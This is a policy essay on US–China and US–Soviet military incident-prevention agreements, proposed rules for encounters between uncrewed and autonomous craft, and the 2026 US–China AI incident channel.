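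*Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (Hughes, 2024) finds little sign that Europe's confidence-building measures on land made governments believe in each other's good intentions. It gives three reasons: governments bargained competitively over the rules and so left gaps in what they had to reveal, they concentrated on measuring the other side's forces instead of its intentions, and the rules did not keep up with new technology. In 1989, for example, there were complaints that Soviet units on exercise were not using their peacetime names, which made it harder for observers to identify them.

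Governments can avoid some mistakes without trusting each other. An American officer who distrusts the Russian government can still use its launch notices, because American sensors can check them.

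## How similar channels have worked between the United States and China

Between 1998 and 2015, the United States and China set up several arrangements that resembled the Cold War channels. They needed them because their forces meet often. *Crisis Avoidance* (Kulkarni, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023), a study of dangerous incidents at sea, found that most encounters between armed forces in Asia's seas and skies from 2010 to 2022 involved these two countries. Both also have nuclear weapons, so their arrangements are the closest available test of whether the US–Soviet designs work for another pair of rivals.

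### What the agreements copied and dropped

The first arrangement was the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the heads of the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed in Beijing on 19 January 1998. Its text, the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, calls for an annual meeting of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. The countries take turns hosting and keep the details of the talks confidential, much as in the INCSEA reviews.

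However, the MMCA has no rules on manoeuvring, no signals and no procedure for reporting a collision. Its negotiators copied INCSEA's review meetings but not the rules those meetings were meant to enforce. The two delegations must also agree on every agenda item, so either can keep an awkward incident off the agenda. They can hold a special meeting about an urgent problem only if both want one. A government that cannot take part need only say so in writing, and either government can leave the agreement with three months' notice, half of what INCSEA requires.

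According to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*, American officials also hoped to use the talks to narrow a legal dispute over military activity in exclusive economic zones. In these zones, which reach up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, the coastal state controls fishing and other resources. The United States holds that foreign warships and surveillance aircraft may operate freely there, while China objects to foreign military surveillance in its zone.

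The US and Chinese defence ministries opened a telephone link in 2008. Unlike the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, it is for conversations between senior officials, so it works only when a senior official in the other capital is willing to take the call.

Presidents Obama and Xi announced two memoranda in November 2014. One set up a voluntary system for the two countries to notify each other of major military activities, beginning with notice of new defence policies and with arrangements for observing exercises. It has no equivalent of the US–Soviet duty to announce every long-range missile launch.

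The other memorandum, on air and sea encounters, is the closest to INCSEA. It relies heavily on existing collision rules, and under it commanders should not shine lights at another vessel's bridge or lasers at its crew (Shugart, 2024, *Uncrewed but Confident*). A 2015 supplement covers encounters between aircraft. The two countries now use the MMCA meetings to review how well they follow these rules, so on paper they have most of what INCSEA provides.

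| Arrangement | Nearest Cold War model | What it kept | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMCA, 1998 | INCSEA's annual review | Yearly meeting of officers, alternating hosts, confidential talks | Rules, signals, a complaints procedure |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | Hotline and risk reduction centres | A direct line between the two capitals | Routine notices that need no senior approval |
| Memorandum on major activities, 2014 | European notification measures | Advance information, exercise observers | A fixed list of events that each side must report |
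| Memorandum on encounters, 2014 and 2015 | INCSEA's rules | Rules and signals for ships and aircraft | Binding force, control by the navies |

### The collision of April 2001

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan without permission, and each government blamed the other's pilot.

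China held the 24 Americans for 11 days and released them after the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing. China returned the aircraft in pieces that summer, after its specialists had months to examine it.

The US–Soviet DMA Agreement of 1989 had procedures for helping a damaged aircraft and its crew after an unintended entry into the other side's territory. Beijing might have refused to apply such rules to a surveillance aircraft, but the MMCA, then three years old, had no comparable procedures for the two governments to start from. They did not hold a special meeting under it until September, in Guam, five months after the crew had returned home.

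The Pentagon also cut back its contacts with the Chinese military after the collision, then "cautiously resumed" them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restarted the defence policy talks in 2002 and received the Chinese defence minister in 2003. Naval talks recovered sooner. The delegations met in Shanghai in April 2002 for only their third annual meeting in four years. *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2002) described "a professional and cooperative atmosphere".

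### The suspension of 2022 and the refused call

The talks became more regular in the following decade. U.S. Pacific Air Forces' *U.S., China Conclude Bilateral Maritime Talks* (2015) reports a four-day session in Hawaii that November and describes the meetings as long-standing.

In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Beijing responded by cancelling that year's MMCA meetings, the defence policy talks and a planned conversation between regional commanders. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises reporting by the South China Morning Post, says that Beijing also suspended the hotline. The Chinese foreign ministry's published list of countermeasures did not mention the hotline, so Beijing may simply have stopped answering it.

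On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The United States said the balloon was being used for spying, and China said it was a civilian craft that had blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, straight after the shootdown, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said this was because the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation between the two militaries.

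The equipment worked, but the Chinese leadership stayed silent in protest, so neither a better line nor a fixed message format would have helped.

The American and Soviet navies had held their 1980 review on schedule despite the invasion of Afghanistan, but Beijing cancelled its review with the United States while dangerous encounters were becoming more common. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The figure comes only from the American side, but even a much smaller increase would have given the officers many incidents to discuss.

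Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met in California in November 2023, and talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) resumed the following April. The Pentagon later reported fewer risky Chinese intercepts. The talks may have helped, although Xi could have ordered both the talks and the greater caution because he wanted calmer relations.

The recovery was also incomplete. In November 2024 China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin at a regional conference, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called this the first breakdown in a year.

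### What was running in late 2026

Dong met Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, in Malaysia a year later. Hegseth announced that the two countries would establish military communication channels and said relations had "never been better", according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*. Most of this was a revival, since such channels had existed for years but had at times fallen out of use, as NDTV's *US, China Agree To Reboot Military Channels To "Deconflict And Deescalate"* (2025) reports.

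Three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 made it politically safer for the officers to meet. In Beijing in May, the presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase was China's, and the White House repeated it in its own fact sheet, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Less than two weeks later, an MMCA working group met in Hawaii.

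At the September summit in Washington, the two militaries made a more specific promise, agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the commitment more loosely, as speeding up work on military crisis communications, and reports that the governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

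Officials from the two defence ministries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) describes this as the fourth meeting of their working group. The MMCA delegations held their annual meeting in Shanghai on 18–20 November, where they reviewed the encounter rules and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN's *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026) adds that the American team came from the Pacific Fleet, the air force, the coast guard and the Pentagon's policy office, and that China did not disclose its own attendees.

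Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Shanghai talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that the two countries would draw up an action plan for the relationship but did not mention the military memorandum. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that work on the memorandum was still slow.

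This time the delay seems to come from Washington. According to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of the Hong Kong newspaper's reporting, Beijing is keen to sign, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much the memorandum should cover. Experts cited there say that the MMCA and similar tools can handle an accidental collision but not a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. The criticism is fair, but Washington and Moscow faced the same choice in 1987 and got their risk reduction centres by leaving crisis management out. A narrow memorandum on notices and contact points would probably be easier to finish and to keep using during a quarrel.

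### Why Beijing objects to safety rules

Chinese officials have often said that the danger comes from American forces operating near China, whatever rules they follow. After the Hawaii talks in May 2026, the Chinese military said it opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China", according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Li Shangfu, then defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace. A day earlier, a Chinese warship had cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait.

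On this view, an agreement that makes surveillance flights safer also makes them easier to approve. An American president may approve fewer patrols off Hainan if they carry a real risk of collision. If both air forces follow an agreed routine, the president has less reason to limit the patrols, and China has helped to protect an activity it wants to stop.

The second part of the objection concerns contact itself. Beijing regularly says that military talks should be based on equality and respect. If the Chinese defence minister takes a call from Washington after it sells arms to Taiwan, that can look like accepting the sale. Shugart, a retired US Navy captain, offers a less charitable reading, in which Chinese officials treat communication links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour and deliberately raise the perception of risk to discourage American operations.

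The United States replies that links are most useful when relations are at their worst, and that using one concedes nothing about Taiwan or the law of the sea. Refusing to talk has not kept American forces away either. American surveillance flights off China resumed about five weeks after the 2001 collision, and patrols continued after Beijing cancelled the talks in 2022. If American forces will come anyway, the lack of rules mainly endangers the crews, and the only person killed in the 2001 collision was a Chinese pilot.

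This is a good argument against relying on risk as a deterrent, although nobody outside the Pentagon can know how many missions it has cancelled or moved because of the danger. The evidence that safety rules encourage American operations is also weak. Kulkarni and colleagues report that the United States has increased its activity in the region since 2018, four years after the memorandum on encounters, but it had much larger reasons, including China's military build-up and its claims in the South China Sea.

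Washington's own record weakens its argument that military contact should stand apart from politics. The United States suspended contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2015). In December 2014, a month after the two memoranda, Congressman Randy Forbes asked the Defense Secretary to review the policy on contacts.

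### Which Soviet conditions were missing

By 1972 the American and Soviet navies could each harass the other, so both gained from rules against it. In 2001 the Chinese navy rarely sailed far from home. The United States flew surveillance aircraft along China's coast, and China flew none along California's, so a rule protecting surveillance would have protected mostly Americans.

China also lacked naval parity with the United States then, but that explains less today. China now has the world's largest navy by number of ships, and risky intercepts became more frequent after it reached that size. A bigger fleet evidently does not create an interest in safety rules if most encounters still happen near one side's coast.

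The disagreement over who may operate in the waters off China probably matters more. American and Soviet ships usually met in waters that neither country claimed. The Black Sea collisions of 1988, which arose from a dispute over the right of passage, were an exception. Off China, many ordinary encounters involve a dispute of that kind. Shugart expects the two governments to disagree about the cause of any accident in the Taiwan Strait or in the parts of the South China Sea that China claims, since Beijing may regard the area as its own. He also points to India and China, whose border agreements did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onwards, though they may have reduced the number of deaths.

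The United States and the Soviet Union settled their Black Sea dispute in 1989 by agreeing on how to interpret the relevant law, but the United States and China have not reached a similar agreement on the exclusive economic zone after 28 years of MMCA talks.

Finally, the Soviet navy wanted its relationship with the Americans for its own sake and helped to protect it. The MMCA is between the two defence ministries, and its delegations include foreign ministry officials. That may have made it easier for Beijing to cancel, though a Chinese navy with its own agreement would still have needed the party leadership's permission to use it.

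The many contacts in 2026 fit the Chinese view that contact follows good relations, so they do not show that Beijing would keep talking through another dispute over Taiwan. Beijing may have a stronger reason to keep talking because each navy operates near the other country's coast. Chinese warships have sailed through the American exclusive economic zone off Alaska, and a Chinese intelligence ship watched a large American-led exercise off Hawaii in 2014. On such voyages, Chinese crews rely on the same freedom of navigation that Beijing disputes closer to home, and they would benefit from the same safety rules as American crews.

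## Proposed rules for encounters between autonomous systems

The safety rules that the United States and China adopted in a 2014 memorandum may not protect uncrewed vessels. The memorandum takes its definition of a military vessel from the law of the sea convention and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which navies around the western Pacific follow voluntarily. Together, these seem to exclude uncrewed craft, according to *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a workshop report from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Shugart found that the memorandum also has no guidance on blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming the link its operators use to steer it.

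### An agreement modelled on INCSEA and prize law

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in their 2021 CNAS paper. The agreement would set rules for encounters involving autonomous systems, mainly at sea and in the air. Horowitz and Scharre borrowed from INCSEA the idea of agreed peacetime conduct, backed by regular consultation between the two militaries.

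Their other model was maritime prize law, which began in the 12th century and governed how warships and privateers treated other ships in wartime. A captain at sea could not ask his government for instructions, so the law settled in advance which ships he could attack, how ships had to identify themselves and what he owed their crews. An autonomous vessel out of contact with its base is in a similar position, except that it can only follow its programming. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, which a human officer can use common sense to interpret in an unexpected situation.

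The agreement could be less formal than INCSEA and need not be legally binding, though governments would have to write it down. It could include notice of deployments to disputed areas and a hotline for incidents. Horowitz and Scharre also discuss marking craft to show how autonomous they are and keeping them out of certain areas. They offer these ideas for study and do not endorse any particular measure.

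Ideally, breaking a rule would hurt the side that broke it. An army that kills prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a government could announce that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired on. If every government did this and kept its word, no autonomous craft would fire first.

Prize law also shows how such rules can fail. In the First World War, submarines could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and governments eventually waged unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule for autonomous craft could fail in the same way if obeying it put the craft at a serious disadvantage.

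The approach has attracted some Chinese interest. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for US–China confidence-building measures that would include military AI, and he used INCSEA as his example.

Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, focuses more on what happens after an accident. She argues that governments have no established procedure for accidents involving autonomous systems and need a way to settle who is responsible and back away from conflict. Her model is the US–Soviet naval rules of the 1970s. She thinks governments should act now, because the technology is mature enough for military use but its future form is still open.

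The history of arms regulation is a reason to be cautious about acting early. The 2021 CNAS paper notes that governments in the late 19th century correctly foresaw the dangers of air attack and poison gas, but often wrote rules that did not suit the weapons when they arrived. An agreement with regular reviews, like INCSEA's, would at least let officers correct such mistakes.

### The measures proposed in 2024

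Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to examine whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. The resulting study, Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024), examines encounters between American and Chinese forces. It covers aircraft, vessels and loitering munitions, which can wait over an area before attacking. It treats remotely steered and autonomous craft alike because they differ mostly in their software, which a rival cannot see.

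Shugart's main proposals are:

- **Amended agreements:** the two US–China memoranda and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea would explicitly cover uncrewed craft.
- **Standard signals:** uncrewed craft would have agreed radio frequencies so that crews could communicate with them where possible.
- **Protection of sensors and links:** neither side would blind the other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or interfere with its control links.
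- **Exclusion zones:** in some areas, uncrewed craft would operate only without weapons.
- **A sign for loss of control:** one side would tell the other when a craft had "gone rogue".
- **No nuclear weapons:** neither side would put them on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines.

INCSEA's negotiators also started from existing collision rules and signals, so the first two proposals follow its method closely. The rule protecting sensors updates INCSEA's ban on shining searchlights at a ship's bridge. The exclusion zones are closer to the DMA Agreement's Special Caution Areas. Shugart doubts the two governments would agree on permanent zones, so he suggests either or both could announce temporary ones when tension rises. INCSEA has no equivalent of the last two measures.

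Shugart recommends that the United States start with a declaration, coordinated with countries such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. American officials would then negotiate small amendments through the existing maritime talks with China and leave the more ambitious measures until later. According to CNAS (2024), either government could exempt its uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear measures, at any time and for as long as it needed.

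That exemption would make the agreement easier to sign but also much weaker than INCSEA, which a government can leave only after six months' notice. Either side could suspend the rules on the first day of a crisis, when its crews would most need to know what the other side's craft would do. The nuclear ban would stay in force, but an expert Shugart interviewed said it might conflict with the American policy of not discussing whether particular ships carry nuclear weapons.

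### What the scenario exercise found

Shugart tested his draft at a workshop in Washington with current and former officials, military officers, scholars and staff from AI companies. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a scenario set in 2030, in which China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands and the United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed craft in the area. Groups of participants considered how the crisis might develop with different confidence-building measures already in place.

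Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused them, or agreed to them and then broke them. Shugart argued that the United States would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway, that a public declaration would put pressure on Beijing, and that predictable American craft would reduce the risk of accidents even if Chinese craft were unpredictable. His first reason suggests that a declaration would change American behaviour very little. Its value would lie in telling Chinese crews what to expect, which would help only if they believed it.

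The exercise also suggested that the measures might not work in a full crisis. Shugart explains that both governments might want to use uncrewed craft to apply pressure without attacking people, and would set the rules aside to do so. He still thinks the rules could help in calmer times by preventing an accident from starting a crisis. That is reasonable, but one exercise at an American think tank is weak evidence of how Chinese commanders would act in a crisis. It is more useful for finding faults in the draft rules.

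The diplomatic setting has since become less favourable. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that China, Russia, Israel and the United States all declined to sign the joint declaration at the third international summit on responsible military AI, held in Spain. Horowitz warned in February 2026 that talks on military AI risked losing touch with what armed forces were doing. Another CIGI paper, *Trust by Design*, calls for US–China measures that include incident notification and joint verification. Rules for encounters require less of governments than joint verification, since neither side has to let the other inspect its systems.

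### An uncrewed vessel that stops answering

Suppose the US Navy sends an armed uncrewed vessel to follow a Russian destroyer in the Sea of Japan. Its operators steer it remotely by satellite. One night the link fails, and the software keeps following its last instruction, which was to move closer. The destroyer's captain sees an armed vessel approaching and gets no reply on the radio.

INCSEA may not apply at all, because it defines a warship partly by its naval crew and the commissioned officer in command, and this vessel has neither on board. The US Navy could argue that the vessel is still a ship. *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025) reports that uncrewed systems can operate independently as ships under the Navy's 2022 legal handbook. Britain registered 23 uncrewed systems as vessels in 2021. But Fletcher and colleagues find too little agreement between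 countries to establish this status as customary international law, so Russia could reject the argument.

If both navies accept that INCSEA applies, the vessel must follow the international collision regulations, which require a proper look-out "by sight and hearing". Fletcher and colleagues think a remote operator using cameras, radar and microphones might meet that standard, although courts have held that relying too heavily on technology is poor seamanship. In this case the operators can no longer monitor the vessel's surroundings, and it is unsettled whether software alone can serve as a look-out.

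Programmers could write some of INCSEA's other rules into the vessel's software. For example, they could stop it from pointing its gun at the destroyer. The duty not to hamper the ship under surveillance is harder to program, because INCSEA leaves the captain to judge how close is too close. A programmer needs a number, so both sides have a new reason to want the fixed minimum distances that the Americans refused in 1972.

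The vessel may also have no equipment that can receive or interpret the Russian crew's signals, whether they flash a light, raise flags or call "U.S. warship" on the radio. The Russian navy could still complain afterwards through the American naval attaché, since that procedure depends on people ashore.

The DMA Agreement fits the vessel better in some ways. Its definition of a ship does not mention a crew. It defines a commander as "the individual with authority to command or lead" a ship, aircraft or unit (United Nations), without requiring this person to be on board. An American operator could therefore be the commander. But the agreement has the commanders of two ships speak by marine radio, which may not reach the operator's base. If the link to the vessel failed, the operator would also still have authority over it but be unable to control it.

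On the high seas, the agreement would cover the vessel's approach only in a Special Caution Area, and the governments are not known to have designated one. The agreement would apply if the vessel continued into Russian waters, since a failed link could count as circumstances beyond the Americans' control. The operators could contact Russian forces by another route, as the agreement requires, but they could not make the vessel leave or go where the Russians directed.

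If Russian jamming had caused the failure, the rule on command networks would be more useful. It protects the systems that control "personnel and equipment", which include a vessel's data link. But the agreement gives personnel "in proximity" to the other side's forces the right to complain. The vessel's operators are far away and may not be able to tell from their screens whether the cause is jamming or a broken antenna.

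### The same encounter under the proposed rules

Amended definitions would settle whether the vessel is covered. If the two governments had declared the area an exclusion zone, the vessel would also be unarmed. The Russian crew could call the vessel on an agreed frequency and get an automatic reply. Once the software detected that it had lost control, the vessel could broadcast the agreed sign, and American officers could confirm it by telephone. The captain would then have good reason to think nobody had ordered the approach, and could turn away while he waited.

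This only works if the two navies agree on what loss of control means. Armed forces want autonomous craft partly because the craft can continue a mission after their communications fail. A vessel can therefore lose its link and still be doing what its commander intended. Announcing every lost link would also show the Russians when their jamming had worked. The US Navy would probably prefer a narrower trigger, such as a vessel leaving its assigned area or failing to obey a command to stop. But a vessel with a serious software fault might not detect that anything was wrong.

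The proposals also conflict in this case. The gentlest way to stop the vessel might be to jam its navigation or dazzle its cameras, but one of Shugart's rules forbids that, and blinding a vessel could make a collision more likely. The captain could fire instead, but if the Americans had adopted the policy of returning fire, the vessel might shoot back at a crew that was only defending itself. An agreement could deal with this by requiring a craft to disable its weapons whenever it broadcasts the loss-of-control sign, and by letting the other side stop it.

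The captain would still have very little time. Shugart points out that modern naval warfare strongly favours the side that attacks effectively first. A captain who suspects the sign is a trick may decide that waiting is too dangerous, and the right of self-defence would allow him to act on that judgement.

### The drone Russia brought down in 2023

*Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* opens with an incident on 14 March 2023, when two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper surveillance drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. For nearly half an hour the jets flew close to the drone and dumped fuel over its wings and sensors. One of them then clipped its propeller, and the American operators had to crash the drone into the sea. Russia later gave medals to the two pilots.

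Shugart argues that the Russian pilots would have broken INCSEA by dumping fuel on the drone and flying in front of it if the drone had had a crew. INCSEA's definition of aircraft covers only crewed ones. The DMA Agreement has no such limit and protects "any military aircraft", but it did not prohibit what the pilots did, because they did not enter American territory, use a laser or jam the drone's controls, and the area was not a Special Caution Area.

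Amending INCSEA's definition would close that gap, but it probably would not have saved the drone. The interception was deliberate, and the 2024 CNAS study acknowledges that confidence-building measures would not have prevented it. The medals also suggest that Moscow approved of the result. With a clear rule, American officers could have raised a violation at the next naval review, but they could hardly have expected a Russian admiral to promise to punish the pilots, as a Soviet admiral did in the 1980s.

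The case is also weak evidence about autonomy, because people directed the Reaper throughout and there was no question of its software misunderstanding an order. But it shows that a state may treat an uncrewed aircraft more roughly than a crewed one, and that the existing rules do not clearly rule this out.

### Judging craft by what they do

Critics can object that rules for autonomous systems are unenforceable because outsiders cannot see whether a system is autonomous. A remotely steered vessel may look identical to an autonomous one, and the same vessel can switch between the two modes. Markings would not solve this, since a navy could mark its vessels falsely. Horowitz and Scharre add that operators have sometimes misunderstood how their own automated systems worked, so a rival relying on a label would probably understand them even less.

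INCSEA's designers did not have to solve a problem like this. Their agreement forbids aiming a gun at the other side's ship, whatever the gunner is thinking. A rule that kept vessels 500 metres apart could work in the same way. The other crew could measure the distance by radar and record a breach without knowing whether a careless operator or a fault in the code had caused it. The 2024 CNAS study therefore recommends building agreements on things that a rival can observe:

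| A rival can usually check | A rival cannot readily check |
|---|---|
| Where an observed craft is and how it moves | Whether a person or software is steering it |
| Its lights, markings and radio broadcasts | How it will respond if someone attacks it |
| Visible weapons on some craft | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |
| Whether it follows the rules in routine encounters | Which state owns or controls it |

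Observation from a passing ship also requires no inspectors, which should make it easier for China to accept. Shugart writes that Chinese experts often see verification as favoring the stronger side and want to build trust before agreeing to it.

Rules on behaviour solve only part of the problem. Two of the best-known proposals, the promise to fire second and the ban on nuclear weapons, depend on items in the right-hand column. A good record is also a limited guide to how software will behave, because a system can perform well for months and then fail in unfamiliar conditions. An update can change its behaviour overnight, and every vessel running the same code may share the same fault. But a navy that accepted a complaint could also correct its whole fleet at once, much faster than it could retrain hundreds of crews.

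### When a government blames the software

A government could send an autonomous vessel to threaten a rival and afterwards claim that it malfunctioned. The rival might be unable to disprove this because it cannot tell whether anyone intended the vessel's actions. Horowitz and Scharre point out that governments already face this doubt with human crews, who can also exceed their orders.

The excuse of a technical fault could sometimes be useful, because two governments that want to end a confrontation may both find a fault easier to accept than an attack. It does harm if one side uses it repeatedly and changes nothing. Kahn's call for a basic mechanism of responsibility suggests holding the government that deployed the craft responsible for its behaviour, whatever the cause. A review could then focus on whether that government had fixed the fault, since the other side would see whether the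 behaviour stopped.

The loss-of-control sign could also make the excuse less convincing. A government that reported a fault while it was happening would be easier to believe than one that first reported it after a protest. To discourage false alarms, the agreement could let the other side tow away any vessel that sent the sign. A navy using the sign as cover would then risk losing the vessel and its secrets. This would require a change to the US–China memorandum, which says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military craft without consent. An honest navy might also hesitate to report a fault if it could lose the vessel by doing so.

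### Whether empty craft invite harassment

Removing the crew makes harassment less risky for both sides. A pilot who rams a drone will not kill its operator, and a government that sends a drone close to a rival's coast does not risk its people being captured. Crews may provoke an uncrewed craft to learn how its software or its operators react.

Shugart replies that this could make war less likely even as incidents become more common. A government can shoot down a drone to show resolve, or lose one of its own, without the public anger that follows a death. The Reaper's crash did not lead to fighting, but one case is not enough to predict how often governments will show restraint. *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, a brief from the think tank CSIS, found that the effect of drones on escalation was not well or consistently understood. Incidents could also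 be more dangerous near a crewed ship, whose captain might take an attack on a drone as the start of an attack on the ship.

Extending INCSEA's rules to uncrewed craft would at least make harassing them a violation. But it would also revive China's objection that safety rules protect American surveillance, and that objection would be stronger for drones because they have no pilot to protect. China would have more reason to accept the extension if it also restricted how armed drones could approach Chinese ships.

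## Reporting AI incidents to a rival government

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online with little human direction, can be harder to detect than an uncrewed vessel, which a destroyer's crew can watch approach on radar. The agent can enter a foreign government's computers and stay unnoticed for weeks, and the officials who eventually find it may not be able to tell an accident from an attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up the AI incident channel, a line for warning each other about such events. Two months later they had published almost nothing about how it would work.

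### How the channel came about

The idea dates to the November 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency channel for AI, and the two sides authorised talks.

The talks began in Geneva in 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The delegation soon turned to export controls, American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought Chinese officials found the danger abstract because China was concentrating on applications of AI. Daniel Remler, a State Department official who took part, doubted they were as uninterested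 as they claimed.

Biden and Xi reached a narrow understanding in Peru that November, but it gave them no way to report an accident. Accounts differ on what it covered. The Los Angeles Times reports that they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report on TAG24, describes a promise that humans would control the decision to fire them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) also describes the understanding as covering decisions to use the weapons. Command and control includes the sensors that detect an attack and the links that carry orders, so if the narrower version is right, as seems likely, both governments may still use AI in those systems.

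Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it uninterested. That changed in the spring of 2026, when the American company Anthropic withheld a powerful new model, Mythos, from public release because hackers could have exploited it. Alarm about Mythos in both capitals led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. China's foreign ministry said afterwards he and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

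American officials left chips out when they proposed an AI alert system to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that the meeting was mainly about trade, with Vice-Premier He Lifeng leading the Chinese side. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called the AI discussion the first of its kind under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

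### The American and Chinese texts

The White House announced the channel late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, and the Chinese government followed on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ by only a few words.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
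| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | Communication about SI incidents | Communication about AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government kept using "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person, so a strict reader could conclude that the American text excludes today's agents. American officials do not seem to mean that, since Bessent uses the term for current models. Still, the channel's operators will need one definition that works in both languages.

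The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese foreign ministry called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The governments can use the channel without settling this disagreement, because reporting an accident doesn't require them to accept any rule about how to build AI.

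### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to compare how they test new models, and he warned against illusions about their differences.

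Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication about AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, but the Chinese account, from Xinhua, does not mention the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

The leaders' meeting was separate from the exchange that the two governments had promised for November. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the governments had confirmed a session for 27 November and were working out its agenda and participants. A 24 November commentary in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the exchange as due that month. Whether the session took place remains unconfirmed.

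Shortly before that date, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents either side would have to report or what should happen after an alert.

### Who runs it

Civilians lead this channel. Bessent and He set up the dialogue as heads of the two trade delegations, according to a Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The announcements give the armed forces no role in it. At the September summit, the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News reported this as a separate commitment.

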